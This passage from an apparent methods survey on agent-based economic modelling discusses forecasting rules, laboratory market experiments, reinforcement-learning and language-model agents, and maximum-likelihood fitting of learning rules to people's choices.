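One reason is that a regression is fitted to past data, which stop being a guide when a new technology changes who sells what. Suppose a firm's sales grow by 10 per period for 40 periods and then stop growing. A naive firm's forecast is 10 too low during the growth but right in the first flat period. A firm that adds the average of its last 40 changes is right during the growth but 10 too high in the first flat period, and after ten flat periods its forecast is still 7.5 too high. Using fewer observations would let it adapt faster, but chance variation would then distort its estimate more. A fixed rule is somewhat wrong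 nearly all the time, but outdated or noisy data can't distort its parameters.

Feedback makes the damage worse, because a firm that produces too much one period and cuts back sharply the next also changes its workers' incomes, and so the sales of other firms. In an economy with regression firms, even the firms still using the fixed weight made larger errors, 0.082 instead of 0.069. The regression firms' own error was 0.685.

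Dosi and colleagues checked other explanations for the forecast errors. Errors rose as firms used more observations, so too little data was not the main problem. The firms using the simple rule did not cause the errors either. When firms had to wait for 30 observations before running regressions, the share of regression firms fell from 79% to 20%, and both kinds of firm made more accurate forecasts. In another test, each firm old enough to run regressions had an even chance of doing so or keeping the simple rule. The regression firms made up 97% of the smallest tenth of firms by market share. When firms could choose whichever method had been more accurate in the last period, the share using regressions fell to 31%, and errors returned to about the level of the fixed rule.

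These results do not fully support the conclusion that simple rules are the rational response to a changing economy. The sophisticated firms used only one method, a linear regression that could set the weight anywhere between −2 and 2. A firm that moved only cautiously away from 0.65 might do better, and Dosi and colleagues say it is an open question whether more advanced methods would help. Technological change also seems to explain only part of the failure. When Dosi and colleagues made innovation much weaker, the regression firms' error fell only from 0.69 to 0.58.

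The result that no simple rule drives out the others also depends on the units in which errors are measured. Dosi and colleagues took β = 0.4 from laboratory experiments that measured errors in units of price, but their model measures errors as fractions of the forecast. With η = 0.7, a rule with a typical squared error of 0.07 has a fitness of about −0.24, and a rule with twice that error has about −0.48. Firms choosing between the two pick the worse one 48% of the time, so their choice is nearly random. Dosi and colleagues report that the results hold for β up to 1, but even then firms would pick the worse rule about 44% of the time. The economy may do well because firms use a mixture of rules, whether or not they learn which is best.

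*Statistical Model Checking of the Keynes+Schumpeter Model* (Blando, Fagiolo and colleagues, 2026) tested the switching version by changing one parameter at a time. Several of the forecasting parameters had much weaker effects on unemployment and growth than the financial and structural ones. The paper used between about 1,450 and 14,000 runs per setting, enough to detect small effects and far more than the usual 50 or 100. For this model, measuring credit conditions is a better first use of limited time than refining the forecasting rules.

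### Objections to the laboratory evidence

With only six people in the market, each forecast has a weight of one sixth, so typing 5.25 instead of 55.25 lowers the price by about 8. In a market of 1,000 people, the same typo would lower the price by 0.05. A larger market would reduce the effect of individual slips, but it would not remove the errors that people share, which were the larger part of the total error. People share these errors because they all watch the same prices, as they do in real markets.

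The experiment also gives only 13 independent observations, because members of a group influence one another through the price. That is enough to support its main result, that all six negative-feedback markets settled quickly and none of the seven positive-feedback markets did. If the sign of the feedback made no difference, the chance of this split would be 1 in 1,716. But 13 markets are too few to estimate how often positive feedback leads to lasting swings rather than slow convergence.

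Students may forecast differently from professionals, but outside evidence suggests that students are not the only people who use these rules. Anufriev and Hommes cite surveys in which foreign-exchange traders reported using simple extrapolation, and Dosi and colleagues cite a 2016 study that found extrapolation in the forecasts of chief financial officers at large American companies. Neither kind of evidence gives the coefficients, so a modeller of professional traders can borrow the form of the rules more safely than the numbers 0.65, 0.4 and 1.3.

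Short horizons are a more serious limitation. Participants forecast one or two rounds ahead, while a pension fund may hold a share for years. Suppose investors hold for ten rounds at 5% interest. Dividends then make up more of the share's value to them, and a change of 1 in the forecast resale price moves today's price by only 1/1.05¹⁰ = 0.61, instead of 0.95 when they hold for one round. If they move their forecasts halfway to the last price, their error shrinks by 19% per round instead of 2%. Colasante, Alfarano and Camacho-Cuena (2019), in *Heuristic Switching Model and Exploration-Explotation Algorithm to describe long-run expectations in LtFEs*, asked participants for long-run forecasts in both kinds of market, and had to modify the switching model to include them. The experiments are also short. Heemeijer and colleagues thought that most positive-feedback markets might converge in time,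 but 50 rounds are too few to tell.

Participants only made forecasts, and a computer did the trading. This separates expectations from trading skill, but it also leaves out part of Friedman's argument for rational agents, in which better-informed traders earn more and gain influence. The six participants always had equal weight in setting the price, however badly they forecast. Some of the share-market experiments included a simulated trader who always expected the rational price and whose weight grew to as much as a quarter when the price moved away from it. Price swings were smaller with this trader but did not always disappear.

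Finally, the experimenters chose the direction and strength of the feedback and kept them constant, while in real markets positive and negative feedback can operate at once. Rising house prices attract buyers who hope for further rises, but they also attract builders. If speculators had three quarters of the weight in the price equation and producers one quarter, the two effects would partly cancel, and a forecast error of 10 would move the price by 4.8 instead of 9.5. People who moved their forecasts halfway to the last price would then halve their error in a little over two rounds instead of 29. A modeller who uses a forecasting rule from the laboratory therefore also needs an estimate of the feedback in the market being modelled.

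## Agents driven by reinforcement learning or language models

In all the models so far, a programmer wrote the agents' decision rules, and the results often depended on the rule chosen. Modellers can now avoid writing the rule in two ways. They can use reinforcement learning, which gives an agent a goal and lets it find a rule by trial and error. Or they can describe the situation to a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, and use its answer as the agent's decision. With both methods, the modeller still makes choices that affect the results, but those choices are harder to spot than a rule written in code.

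### Firms that learn to maximise profit

*Simulating the Economic Impact of Rationality through Reinforcement Learning and Agent-Based Modelling* (Brusatin, Padoan and colleagues, 2024) starts from an existing model of a whole economy, with 1,000 workers, 100 firms that make consumer goods, 20 that make machines, and a bank. Each period, every consumer visits a few consumer-goods firms at random and buys from the cheapest first, then from the next cheapest if there is money left. Firms can't store unsold goods.

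The original firms follow a hand-written rule based on whether they sold all their output and how their price compared with the market average.

| | Demand met or exceeded output | Some goods left unsold |
|---|---|---|
| Price below average | Raise the price by a random percentage | Cut output by a fraction ρ of the unsold amount |
| Price at or above average | Raise output by a fraction ρ of the unmet demand | Cut the price by a random percentage |

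Suppose the average price is 10, ρ is 0.5, and a firm made 100 units when customers wanted 120. If it charged 11, it plans to make 110 next time at the same price. If it charged 9, it keeps its output target and raises its price.

Brusatin and colleagues replaced between 1 and 20 of the 100 firms with learners. A learner sees the same two signals, each rounded to the nearest of a fixed set of levels. It then picks a percentage change in price and another in output from a short list. For every pair of a situation s and an action a, it stores an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run profit from taking that action there. After each period it revises the estimate:

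new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ × the highest Q in the next situation)

This is the purchasing manager's value update, except that the estimate moves towards the latest result r plus the discounted value of the situation the action leads to, instead of towards r alone. Brusatin and colleagues set the learning rate α at 0.1 and the discount factor γ, which sets the weight of the future, at 0.95. If the old estimate is 50, this period's profit is 8 and the best estimate in the next situation is 60, the target is 8 + 0.95 × 60 = 65 and the new estimate is 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 65 = 51.5.

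The reward r is the firm's profit after inflation, or −100 if the firm goes bankrupt. The effect of this penalty, like that of choice noise, depends on the units. In an economy where profits run into the thousands, a penalty of 100 would hardly discourage a firm from risking bankruptcy.

The learners trained for 100 episodes of 5,000 periods each, which is 500,000 decisions per firm, or 125,000 years if a period is a quarter. The training is therefore a way to find a good strategy but doesn't measure how quickly a real firm would find it. The learners acted at random in the first episode and explored less over time. From the 45th episode on, only 1% of their actions were random. After training, they stopped updating their estimates and always took the action with the highest one.

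### Three strategies and their effects on the economy

The strategy a learner found depended on how many firms each consumer visited and on how many other learners there were.

When consumers visited only two firms, a single learner produced very little and charged extremely high prices, which Brusatin and colleagues call the market power strategy. It works because some shoppers arrive after the cheaper firm has sold out. If each firm has an independent one in five chance of having sold out, the more expensive of two firms gets one shopper in five, but the most expensive of five gets a shopper only when the other four have all sold out, which happens once in 625 visits.

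When consumers visited more firms, a single learner switched to dumping, keeping its price just below its competitors' and selling large quantities. When consumers visited five firms and three or more learners shared one table of estimates, dumping was no longer profitable. The learners instead produced moderate quantities and sold them at about the market price. Brusatin and colleagues call this outcome perfect competition, though they admit that this stretches the term.

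Learners with separate tables earned more on average than learners with a shared one. Three of them could all keep dumping, but four or more split into groups with different strategies, and 15 or more used all three strategies at once. They did this without communicating, since each learned which strategy earned the most given what the others were doing.

Total output was higher with any number of learners than with none, but the effect on stability depended on the learners' strategy. Dumping drove some of the rule-following firms into bankruptcy and made output fluctuate more, while learners in perfect competition made output fluctuate less than in the original model. In another test, when all households suddenly became 30% more inclined to spend, the economies with seven learners met the extra demand sooner and with less inflation.

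Brusatin and colleagues conclude that more rational firms always raise output, but all their economy-wide results come from markets where consumers visited five firms. When consumers visit only two, a learning firm produces very little and charges a high price, so more rational firms could lower output there. Anyone applying the result to a market with little competition would first need to simulate that case.

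The result also seems to contradict Dosi and colleagues, whose simulated economy did much worse when firms replaced simple forecasting rules with regressions. But those firms had at most 40 observations of their own sales and were trying to forecast accurately, whereas the learners had half a million practice decisions and were trying to make money.

### Are the learners fully rational?

Brusatin and colleagues call their learners "fully rational" because they explicitly maximise a reward, unlike firms that follow a fixed rule. They acknowledge that the learners see only part of the economy, but argue that real firms can't observe everything either and that computing the true equilibrium would be infeasible.

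These are good reasons for using the method, but they don't justify the label. A learner doesn't observe its own debts or cash, so two learners with the same price and the same unsold stock take the same action, even if one is rich and the other is nearly bankrupt. Learners also can't tell a boom from a recession or remember what happened two periods ago. An agent with such an incomplete representation of its situation is boundedly rational.

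The higher profits of learners with separate tables support the same conclusion. The shared strategy was the best that learners could find when they all had to behave alike, and different training arrangements led to different "rational" behaviour. The learners are therefore an example of the fourth kind of benchmark, the best policy an algorithm can find, and they show that firms could earn much more than they do under the hand-written rule. However, part of the learners' advantage may come from their wider choice of actions, since the original firms never change price and output in the same period. Limiting a learner to one change per period would show how much of the advantage comes from this wider choice.

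The households in this economy also kept their fixed rules, so they never learned to avoid an overpriced firm. *ABIDES-Economist* (Dwarakanath, Vyetrenko and colleagues, 2024) presents a simulator in which households, firms, the central bank and the government can all learn. This suits questions about policy, because people may change their behaviour in response to a new policy. It also makes learning harder, because each agent's environment keeps changing as the others learn.

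### Learners with deliberate limits

A learner that maximises profit is a poor model of people who don't. Evans and Ganesh (2024), in *Learning and Calibrating Heterogeneous Bounded Rational Market Behaviour with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, therefore make it costly for a learner to depart from its habits. Let q(a) be the probability that the agent would choose action a out of habit, and π(a) the probability under its learned strategy. The agent maximises

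expected reward − λ × (sum over all actions of π(a) × log(π(a)/q(a))).

The sum is zero if the agent sticks to its habits and grows as the agent moves away from them. With λ = 0 the agent is an ordinary learner, and with a very large λ it never changes its habits. For a single choice, the best compromise is to pick each action with probability proportional to q(a) × e^(U(a)/λ), where U(a) is the action's reward.

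Suppose a purchasing manager can learn that supplier A is worth 0.75 and supplier B 0.5, but she is used to ordering from B nine times out of ten.

| λ | Chance that she orders from A | The same without a habit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Almost 1 | Almost 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.56 |

The last column is the softmax rule from the section on learning, with λ in place of τ.

Evans and Ganesh apply the limits on rationality during training so that agents learn to deal with one another's mistakes. Agents trained as perfect learners, with mistakes added afterwards, would never learn this. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that trains only against perfect opponents plays each move a third of the time. It would keep doing so against someone who always plays scissors, even though it could win every round with rock.

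Evans and Ganesh draw the λ values of 100 agents from a normal distribution, so they estimate only its mean and spread rather than 100 separate values. They try 42 combinations and keep the one that best fits the data. A single neural network controls all the agents and takes each agent's λ as an input. The program sets negative draws to 0. At the widest spread they tried, this would leave about 16% of agents with no limits on their rationality.

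Evans and Ganesh compared the method with records of people, mostly students, in three kinds of laboratory market. In the first, two retailers each need 50 units, and a supplier has only 90 to share out in proportion to their requests. Each can ask for up to 100, and rational retailers both ask for 100 and get 45. The participants mostly asked for between 60 and 80. In the second, two or three firms choose how much to produce, and in the third, producers forecast a crop price. Evans and Ganesh fitted the two parameters to half of the data, predicted the other half, and repeated this five times with different splits. The table gives the average prediction errors.

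| Market | Rational equilibrium | Ordinary learners | Limited learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two retailers | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| Two producers | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Three producers | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Crop price | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The ordinary learners ended up close to the rational equilibrium, so they predicted people's behaviour about as badly as the equilibrium did. The limited learners did much better, but only they had parameters fitted to human data. Both halves of the data also came from the same experiments, so the test doesn't show that a λ estimated in one market would hold in another.

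In these tests Evans and Ganesh assumed no habits, so the agents were in effect softmax choosers with different amounts of noise. In games this small, a modeller can calculate such behaviour without training a neural network. The method is more useful in large simulations, where nobody can work out the best response by hand. Habits could matter there too. Real producers preferred round numbers such as 15 and 25, and when Evans and Ganesh built this preference into q, the fit improved. They left that version out of the comparison because they had added the preference after seeing the data.

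### Language models as forecasters

A modeller can use a language model as an agent without training it or specifying a reward. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 nearly the same instructions as the human participants in the last section's two-market forecasting experiment, where the rational price was 60. Each market consisted of six copies of a model, and in each round every copy wrote out its reasoning before giving its forecast.

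The researchers tried memories of 1, 3 and 5 messages and temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0. Memory was the number of its own earlier messages, including its reasoning, that a copy saw again. Temperature controls how random a language model's answers are.

Memory mattered more, as GPT-4's prices did not settle in either market with a memory of 1 but settled in both with a memory of 3 or more. Even with a memory of 1, every copy still saw the full price history. Under negative feedback, GPT-4 reached equilibrium in 10 to 15 rounds, close to the 10 or so that people need, while GPT-3.5 took about 25. Under positive feedback, GPT-3.5's prices swung widely, but more slowly than in markets of people, and GPT-4's soon settled slightly above 60.

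The researchers also fitted the first-order forecasting rule to each copy. In the human markets, the average weight on the last price change was 0.67 under positive feedback and 0 under negative feedback. GPT-4 came close to both figures, and GPT-3.5 followed trends more strongly than people did under positive feedback. But the copies varied less than people did. Under positive feedback, one group of human participants started from the last price and another adjusted gradually, and the copies had no equivalent of the first group. A simulation that depends on differences between traders would therefore miss some of those differences.

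The main comparison uses a memory of 3 and a temperature of 1.0 because this combination seemed to match people best. Someone simulating a market without human data couldn't choose the settings this way.

The agents' written reasoning is also an unreliable guide to their decisions. In one GPT-3.5 market, a price rise ended when one copy of the model cut its forecast by 2.5, even though its written explanation was that it expected the price to keep rising. The researchers attribute the cut to randomness from the high temperature setting.

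### What newer models do

These results date from March and April 2024. *Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 more recent models, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, in a related experiment with positive feedback only. The experiment used the share market in which forecasts could go up to 1,000 and human groups produced large bubbles. A bubble here means that the price stays above 300 for at least three rounds. The table shows the human groups and five of the models.

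| Forecasters | Average price | Markets with a bubble | Rounds from start to peak | Forecasters with biased forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 204 | 83% | 15.6 | 69% |
| Qwen3-14B | 255 | 100% | 6.6 | 75% |
| o3 | 145 | 100% | 8.2 | 22% |
| GPT-4.1 | 60 | 0% | – | 81% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 61 | 0% | – | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60 | 0% | – | 0% |

Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model that anyone can download, behaved most like people, though its bubbles grew more than twice as fast as theirs. With its reasoning switched off, it produced no bubbles. The strongest models found the rational price, or something close to it, and stayed there. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025) reports a similar pattern for judgements about games. From OpenAI's o3 to its later GPT-5, the answers moved closer to game theory and further from people's. A modeller who replaces a language model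 with a newer one may therefore get agents that behave less like people.

Single-model markets also don't show how a model behaves among different models. Saxena and colleagues put one copy of Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5 Mini in a market with five copies of Qwen3-14B. Both started by forecasting 60, lost points and switched to following the trend, as some people do. Gemini 3 Flash earned more, 536 points per round against 320, by reasoning about what the others would forecast, and its markets had sharper bubbles. In markets of six different models, bubbles appeared in about half of 50 runs, although only two of the six models produced bubbles in single-model markets.

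These mixed markets are worth studying for their own sake because companies have begun to use language models in real trading. In simulations of that trading, the agents are the same kind as the real ones, so they don't need to resemble people.

### Prompting for a particular bias

If a language model is too rational, a modeller can instruct it to be less rational. Yee and Koh (2026), in *Large Language Models as Calibrated Measurement Instruments for Behavioral Parameters*, gave four language models descriptions of six kinds of investor, such as one who finds losses especially painful, and measured eight biases. The table shows five. Loss aversion is the weight people put on a loss relative to an equal gain. Anchoring is the influence of an arbitrary starting number on an estimate. The disposition effect is the tendency to sell winning shares too early and hold on to losing ones.

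| Bias | "Rational investor" prompt | Strongest prompt | People | Gap between strongest prompt and people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion | 1.12 | 3.00 | 2.25 | 33% |
| Following the crowd | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 29% |
| Extrapolating trends | 0.44 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 47% |
| Anchoring | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 56% |
| Disposition effect | 0.06 | 0.21 | 1.60 | 87% |

The prompts clearly changed behaviour. Yee and Koh class the first four biases as strongly validated, which they define as within 20% of the human value, but none of the four maxima meets that standard. For the first three, the human value lies between the values the two prompts produce, so an intermediate prompt might reproduce it. For anchoring, even the "rational" prompt gives a value above the human one.

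Mixing prompts doesn't solve the problem either. If 60% of agents have a loss aversion of 3.00 and 40% have 1.12, the average is 2.25, but no agent has a value near that.

Yee and Koh then put the extrapolation value of 0.88 into a small simulated share market. Price rises tended to continue in the short run and reverse later, as they do in real markets. The human value of 0.60 produced the same pattern and came slightly closer to the short-run figure for American shares. The test therefore confirms that extrapolation can cause such patterns, but gives no reason to prefer the language model's value. The method also depends on human studies for its target value, so it can't replace them.

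Yee and Koh found almost no disposition effect, while Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, found a pronounced one among language models trading in a simulated auction. Yee and Koh recommend a temperature between 0.5 and 0.7 because estimates became much noisier at 1.0, whereas del Rio-Chanona and colleagues recommend high variability. The two teams had different aims, and since noise makes measurements less precise but populations more varied, the right setting may depend on the purpose.

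### How much the wording matters

In an ordinary agent-based model, an agent's decision rule is written in code, so two programmers who implement it correctly get the same behaviour. When the rule is written in a prompt, the language model has to interpret it, and rewording the rule may change the agent's behaviour even if the meaning stays the same.

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, measured the size of this problem in a ten-period game with four agents. In each period, every agent received 20 credits and decided how many to put into a shared project. Each credit contributed returned 0.4 to every member, so the group gained and the contributor lost. Agents could also pay to punish one another. Liu and colleagues added one sentence to every agent's description, such as one expressing a dislike of ending up with less than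 the others, and compared the result with a run that differed only in that sentence. They wrote 26 versions of each of five sentences and used four language models, for 1,608 runs.

Without any added sentence, agents contributed in 84.8% of their decisions. The next table shows how three of the sentences changed this figure.

| Sentence added | Average change, in percentage points | What happened with other wordings or positions |
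|---|---|---|
| Take whatever leaves you the most credits | −78.6 | Every wording lowered contributions |
| Put in what you expect others to put in | +12.0 | Lost two thirds of its effect when moved near the start of the description |
| Dislike having less than the others | +0.4 | Half the wordings had the opposite effect to the other half |

A modeller who tested the last idea with only one wording would have been as likely to conclude that it raises cooperation as that it lowers it.

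More runs help only up to a point. Samples of four combinations of model and wording nearly always identified the strongest of the five sentences, but samples of 40 matched the full study's conclusions about all five only 80% of the time. Repeating one wording many times does not reduce the uncertainty about wording.

The language models also produced behaviour that the modellers had not specified. In a simulation of a mid-twentieth-century American neighbourhood, white households moved out at a rate of 5.8% per half-year and Black households at 3.4%, before Liu and colleagues had added any rule about race. In the contribution game, people in the original experiment kept contributing when they could punish one another, but the agents contributed less over time. Agents who had just been punished gave no more than the others. Giving the agents a sentence about being willing to spend to make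 a point led to 15.6 more punishments per run, but they did not contribute more often.

Liu and colleagues' method is a sensible minimum for anyone who uses prompted agents. The modeller first checks that the simulated world works, predicts the direction of the effect, and compares each rule with a matching run without it, over many wordings and several models. Finally, the modeller checks in the logs that the effect came about in the way the theory claims. In another of their games, a sentence about copying other people raised contributions in the first period, but copying can't explain the rise because nobody had yet seen what others gave.

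### When each approach is worth its cost

Reinforcement learning is worth using when the agent has a clear goal, makes the same kind of decision many times, and faces a problem too large to solve exactly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) finds that exact methods, where they work, generally match or beat it. The survey also warns that the algorithms are sensitive to their settings and can settle on a poor strategy without any sign of failure. A modeller should therefore first test the method on a small version of the problem with a known answer, and train several times from different seeds. The method suits models of large firms that set prices with software. For people who decide a few times with little feedback, a learner with half a million practice rounds is an unrealistic model, unless the modeller limits it as Evans and Ganesh do.

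Language models suit decisions that depend on things that are hard to turn into numbers, such as the wording of an offer or a rumour about a supplier. They are also a cheap way to test an experiment before paying participants. They are slow in large simulations. A thousand managers who each decide 100 times need 100,000 answers per run. At one second per answer and 100 answers at a time, a run takes about 17 minutes, and a hundred runs with different seeds take about 28 hours. The manager's simple learning rule takes seconds. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies*, surveyed simulated economies and found that few of them use validated mechanisms, so there are few tested designs to copy.

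The first of three risks specific to language models is that a model may have been trained on text about the experiment. Saxena and colleagues asked each model to identify their experiment from its instructions. Several of the stronger ones, including GPT-4.1, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, identified it and its main result, and Gemini 3 Flash sometimes referred to the price equation, which it had not been given. None could report how high prices had risen in the human bubbles. Even when a model identifies an experiment, it may not reproduce the results. According to *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), two models usually identified a well-known experiment on trust but still didn't behave like its participants.

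Changing an experiment's numbers is a useful check on whether a language model is remembering the answer. The participants in the share market knew that the dividend was 3 and the interest rate 5%, which gives a rational price of 3/0.05 = 60. With a dividend of 4.2 the rational price is 84, so a model that still forecasts 60 is remembering the original answer. The check doesn't show whether a model remembers how the market works, which can help it just as much.

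The second risk is that results depend on the prompt and the choice of model. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) points out that earlier studies typically tested three to seven models from one or two companies, which makes it hard to tell whether a result is general or reflects one company's training choices.

The third risk is that companies change and withdraw their models. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues give the exact versions they used and the dates, but nobody can repeat their experiment once OpenAI stops offering those versions. Fixing the random seed makes OpenAI's answers only mostly repeatable, and Google's service doesn't allow it, according to Saxena and colleagues. Yee and Koh report that estimates from two OpenAI models released three months apart had a correlation above 0.85. But the correlation would be perfect even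 if the newer model doubled every estimate, so it doesn't show that one model can replace the other.

Researchers can avoid this problem by using a model that anyone can download and keeping a copy of it with every prompt and answer. They can also fit a simple rule to the language model's answers, as del Rio-Chanona and colleagues did with the forecasts, and use that rule in the simulation. The rule takes almost no computing power and never changes, but unlike the language model, it cannot respond to a rumour or the wording of an offer.

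## Measuring decision rules in people and firms

A modeller can fit a simple rule to people's decisions, as del Rio-Chanona and colleagues did with a language model's answers. The modeller records the decisions, finds the parameter values that make those decisions most likely, and gives the values to the simulated agents. The result depends on how much the modeller can infer about the rule from the recorded decisions.

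### Where the evidence comes from

Suppose a modeller wants to know how a late delivery affects real purchasing managers. There are four main sources of evidence.

| Source | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory task | Every option, result and choice, under conditions the researcher sets | Experience, colleagues and real stakes |
| Survey | The aims and beliefs of many people, including those who never change anything | How strongly these affect what people do |
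| Company or trading records | Real decisions about real money | What the manager knew, and which options she rejected |
| Interviews | Reasons the researcher had not thought of | How common or how strong each reason is |

Company records are easy to misread. A manager who stays with an unreliable supplier may be slow to learn, or she may have won a discount that isn't recorded in the order file. In a laboratory task, the researcher knows exactly what each participant saw. Steinbacher and colleagues point out that laboratories can also collect data that no company file contains, such as what people expected before each result. They also list newer sources, including phone records, social media and census data, but these are more useful for studying who meets whom than how people decide.

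### Fitting a learning rule to one person's choices

*Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) explains the usual method, maximum likelihood. The likelihood of a pair of parameter values is the probability that an agent with those values would make exactly the choices the person made, given the results the person saw. The researcher calculates it by multiplying together the probabilities of the individual choices.

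Suppose a manager places six orders and starts with an estimate of 0.5 for each supplier. The table compares two quite different pairs of learning rate φ and choice noise τ. It lists her estimates just before each order, with A's first.

| Order | Choice and result | Estimates, φ = 0.2 | Probability of choice, τ = 0.2 | Estimates, φ = 0.6 | Probability of choice, τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
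| 1 | A, on time | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.500 |
| 2 | A, on time | 0.60, 0.50 | 0.622 | 0.80, 0.50 | 0.646 |
| 3 | B, late | 0.68, 0.50 | 0.289 | 0.92, 0.50 | 0.302 |
| 4 | A, late | 0.68, 0.40 | 0.802 | 0.92, 0.20 | 0.808 |
| 5 | A, late | 0.54, 0.40 | 0.673 | 0.37, 0.20 | 0.583 |
| 6 | B, on time | 0.44, 0.40 | 0.456 | 0.15, 0.20 | 0.526 |
| | Likelihood | | 0.0221 | | 0.0242 |

At the third order, for example, the slow learner chooses B with probability e^(0.5/0.2) / (e^(0.5/0.2) + e^(0.68/0.2)) = 0.289. The two likelihoods are almost the same, and neither is far above 0.0156, the likelihood for a manager who tosses a coin. A higher learning rate widens the gap between the two estimates, but more noise makes the manager respond less to a given gap, so the two changes largely cancel out.

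The two pairs would still behave differently in a simulation. Suppose a manager has settled on estimates of 0.75 for A and 0.5 for B, and A then delivers late. The probability that she orders from B next time rises from 22% to 38% under the first pair and from 38% to 60% under the second. A researcher can therefore tell the pairs apart by observing her choices in situations like this. If she ordered from B in 12 of 20 such cases, that result would be more than seven times as probable under the second pair as under the first.

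Researchers usually add the logarithms of the probabilities rather than multiply the probabilities, because even the product of the probabilities of 1,100 coin tosses is so small that double-precision arithmetic rounds it to zero. Wilson and Collins advise starting the search for the best parameter values from many different points, because it can stop at a local peak, as a firm can in an NK landscape. A best value at the edge of the permitted range is often a warning sign.

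### Checking that the method can find the right answer

Before trusting fitted values, a researcher should test the method on data where the answer is known. Wilson and Collins call this parameter recovery.

1. Pick a learning rate and a choice noise.
2. Simulate an agent with those values in the same task, with the same number of choices as the real participants make.
3. Fit the rule to the simulated choices.
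4. Repeat with many other values, and plot the fitted values against the true ones.

Wilson and Collins simulated 1,000 agents, each making 1,000 choices between two slot machines that paid out 20% and 80% of the time, and fitted the model to those choices. The fitted values of τ agreed fairly well with the true ones when τ was between 0.1 and 1, and less well outside that range. With very little noise, agents behave almost identically whatever the value of τ. With a lot of noise, their choices reveal little about what they have learned. *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty* (2025) reports the same failure when choices are nearly random.

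The researcher should also check whether the fitted values are correlated with one another when the true ones were not. If they are, a change in one parameter can be offset by a change in the other, as in the six orders above. *Removal of reinforcement improves instrumental performance in humans* describes an experiment in which this problem was so severe that the researchers could not estimate the learning rate and the noise separately. They fixed the learning rate at 0.06 for everyone and repeated the analysis with six values between 0.01 and 0.20. Their recovery test then gave correlations above 0.99, but it covered only the parameters they had left free, so it provides no evidence that 0.06 was right.

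Even a perfect recovery test does not show that people follow the rule. A person who only remembers the last few results can look like a fast learner. *Modeling decision dynamics disentangles working memory, cognitive control and reinforcement learning* (2026) reports that memory and gradual learning can produce partly similar patterns in choice data, and that adding response times helped to separate them.

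### Comparing rival rules on new choices

A rule with more parameters nearly always fits the data better, even when it describes the person worse. Wilson and Collins give the extreme case of a rule with one parameter per choice, which fits those choices perfectly but can't predict any others. A fairer test is to fit each rule to some of the choices and see how well it predicts the rest.

Suppose that under a rival rule, the manager ignores delivery results and orders from A two thirds of the time. She ordered from A four times out of six, so the rival rule's likelihood is (2/3)⁴ × (1/3)² = 0.0219. This is almost the same as the learning rule's, but the rival rule has one parameter instead of two. The researcher then looks at her next three orders, which all go to B and all arrive on time.

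| Rule, fitted to orders 1 to 6 | Probability of orders 7 to 9 |
|---|---|
| Ignores results | 0.04 |
| Learns, φ = 0.2, τ = 0.2 | 0.34 |
| Learns, φ = 0.6, τ = 0.5 | 0.50 |

The new orders clearly fit learning from results better than ignoring results. But a manager who repeats her last order out of habit would also have stayed with B. To separate habit from learning, the researcher needs to see what the manager does after B delivers late.

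Holding out later orders, or whole people, is better than holding out orders picked at random from the middle of a sequence, because each choice depends on the results before it. Researchers can also check beforehand whether their comparison would pick the right rule, by simulating data from each rule and fitting all the rules to it. *How the self-concept structures social role learning* (2025) reports such a check with 200 simulated data sets, in which the comparison identified every rule.

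### Averages, types and distributions

Once a researcher has fitted a rule to many people, the modeller has to decide how much of the variation between them to keep. The simplest option is a single average rule, but it may not describe any of them.

Suppose 1,000 managers order from the same supplier. Half of them never leave, and the other half leave for good after one late delivery. When the supplier is first late with everyone's orders, 500 managers leave, an average probability of 50%. If the supplier is late twice more, the other 500 will all remain, because everyone who would leave over a late delivery has already left. A rule that gives every manager a 50% chance of leaving each time would predict that only 125 remain. A researcher who saw only the totals might conclude that managers become more loyal with time, although no manager has changed.

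Types suit a population like this one, which falls into distinct groups. Where people differ by degrees, a distribution is better, but copying it from the fitted values exaggerates the differences because each value contains estimation error. If the true learning rates have a standard deviation of 0.10 and the errors one of 0.15, the fitted values will have one of 0.18. Methods that pull each person's estimate towards typical values reduce this error. In a test with 100 simulated participants, *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters* found correlations between true and fitted values of 0.65 to 0.76 when it fitted each person separately, and 0.74 to 0.90 when it used such a method. No method could recover one extra parameter in a more complicated rule. *Sufficient reliability of the behavioral and computational readouts* likewise found simpler rules easier to recover.

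The other problem is that drawing parameters from normal distributions can produce impossible agents. *Positive affect modulates memory by regulating the influence of reward prediction errors* reports an average learning rate of 0.73 with a spread of 0.19, and an average 1/τ (the inverse of choice noise) of 4.9 with a spread of 2.9. In normal distributions with these values, about 8% of agents would have a learning rate above 1, and about 5% would have a negative 1/τ, which makes them prefer the option they think worse. Drawing whole pairs of values from the fitted participants avoids such agents and preserves any relationship between the two parameters.

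### Forest owners in two European regions

A forestry project began with interviews and went on to simulation. The interviews identified what influenced forest managers but, according to *Key factors influencing forest practitioners' decisions*, could not show how strong each influence was. The researchers therefore surveyed 2,151 people who own or manage forests in 13 countries. Feliciano, Franzini and colleagues (2025), in *Decision rules, parameters, and narratives for modelling*, used a clustering algorithm to sort them into five types by what they wanted from their forests.

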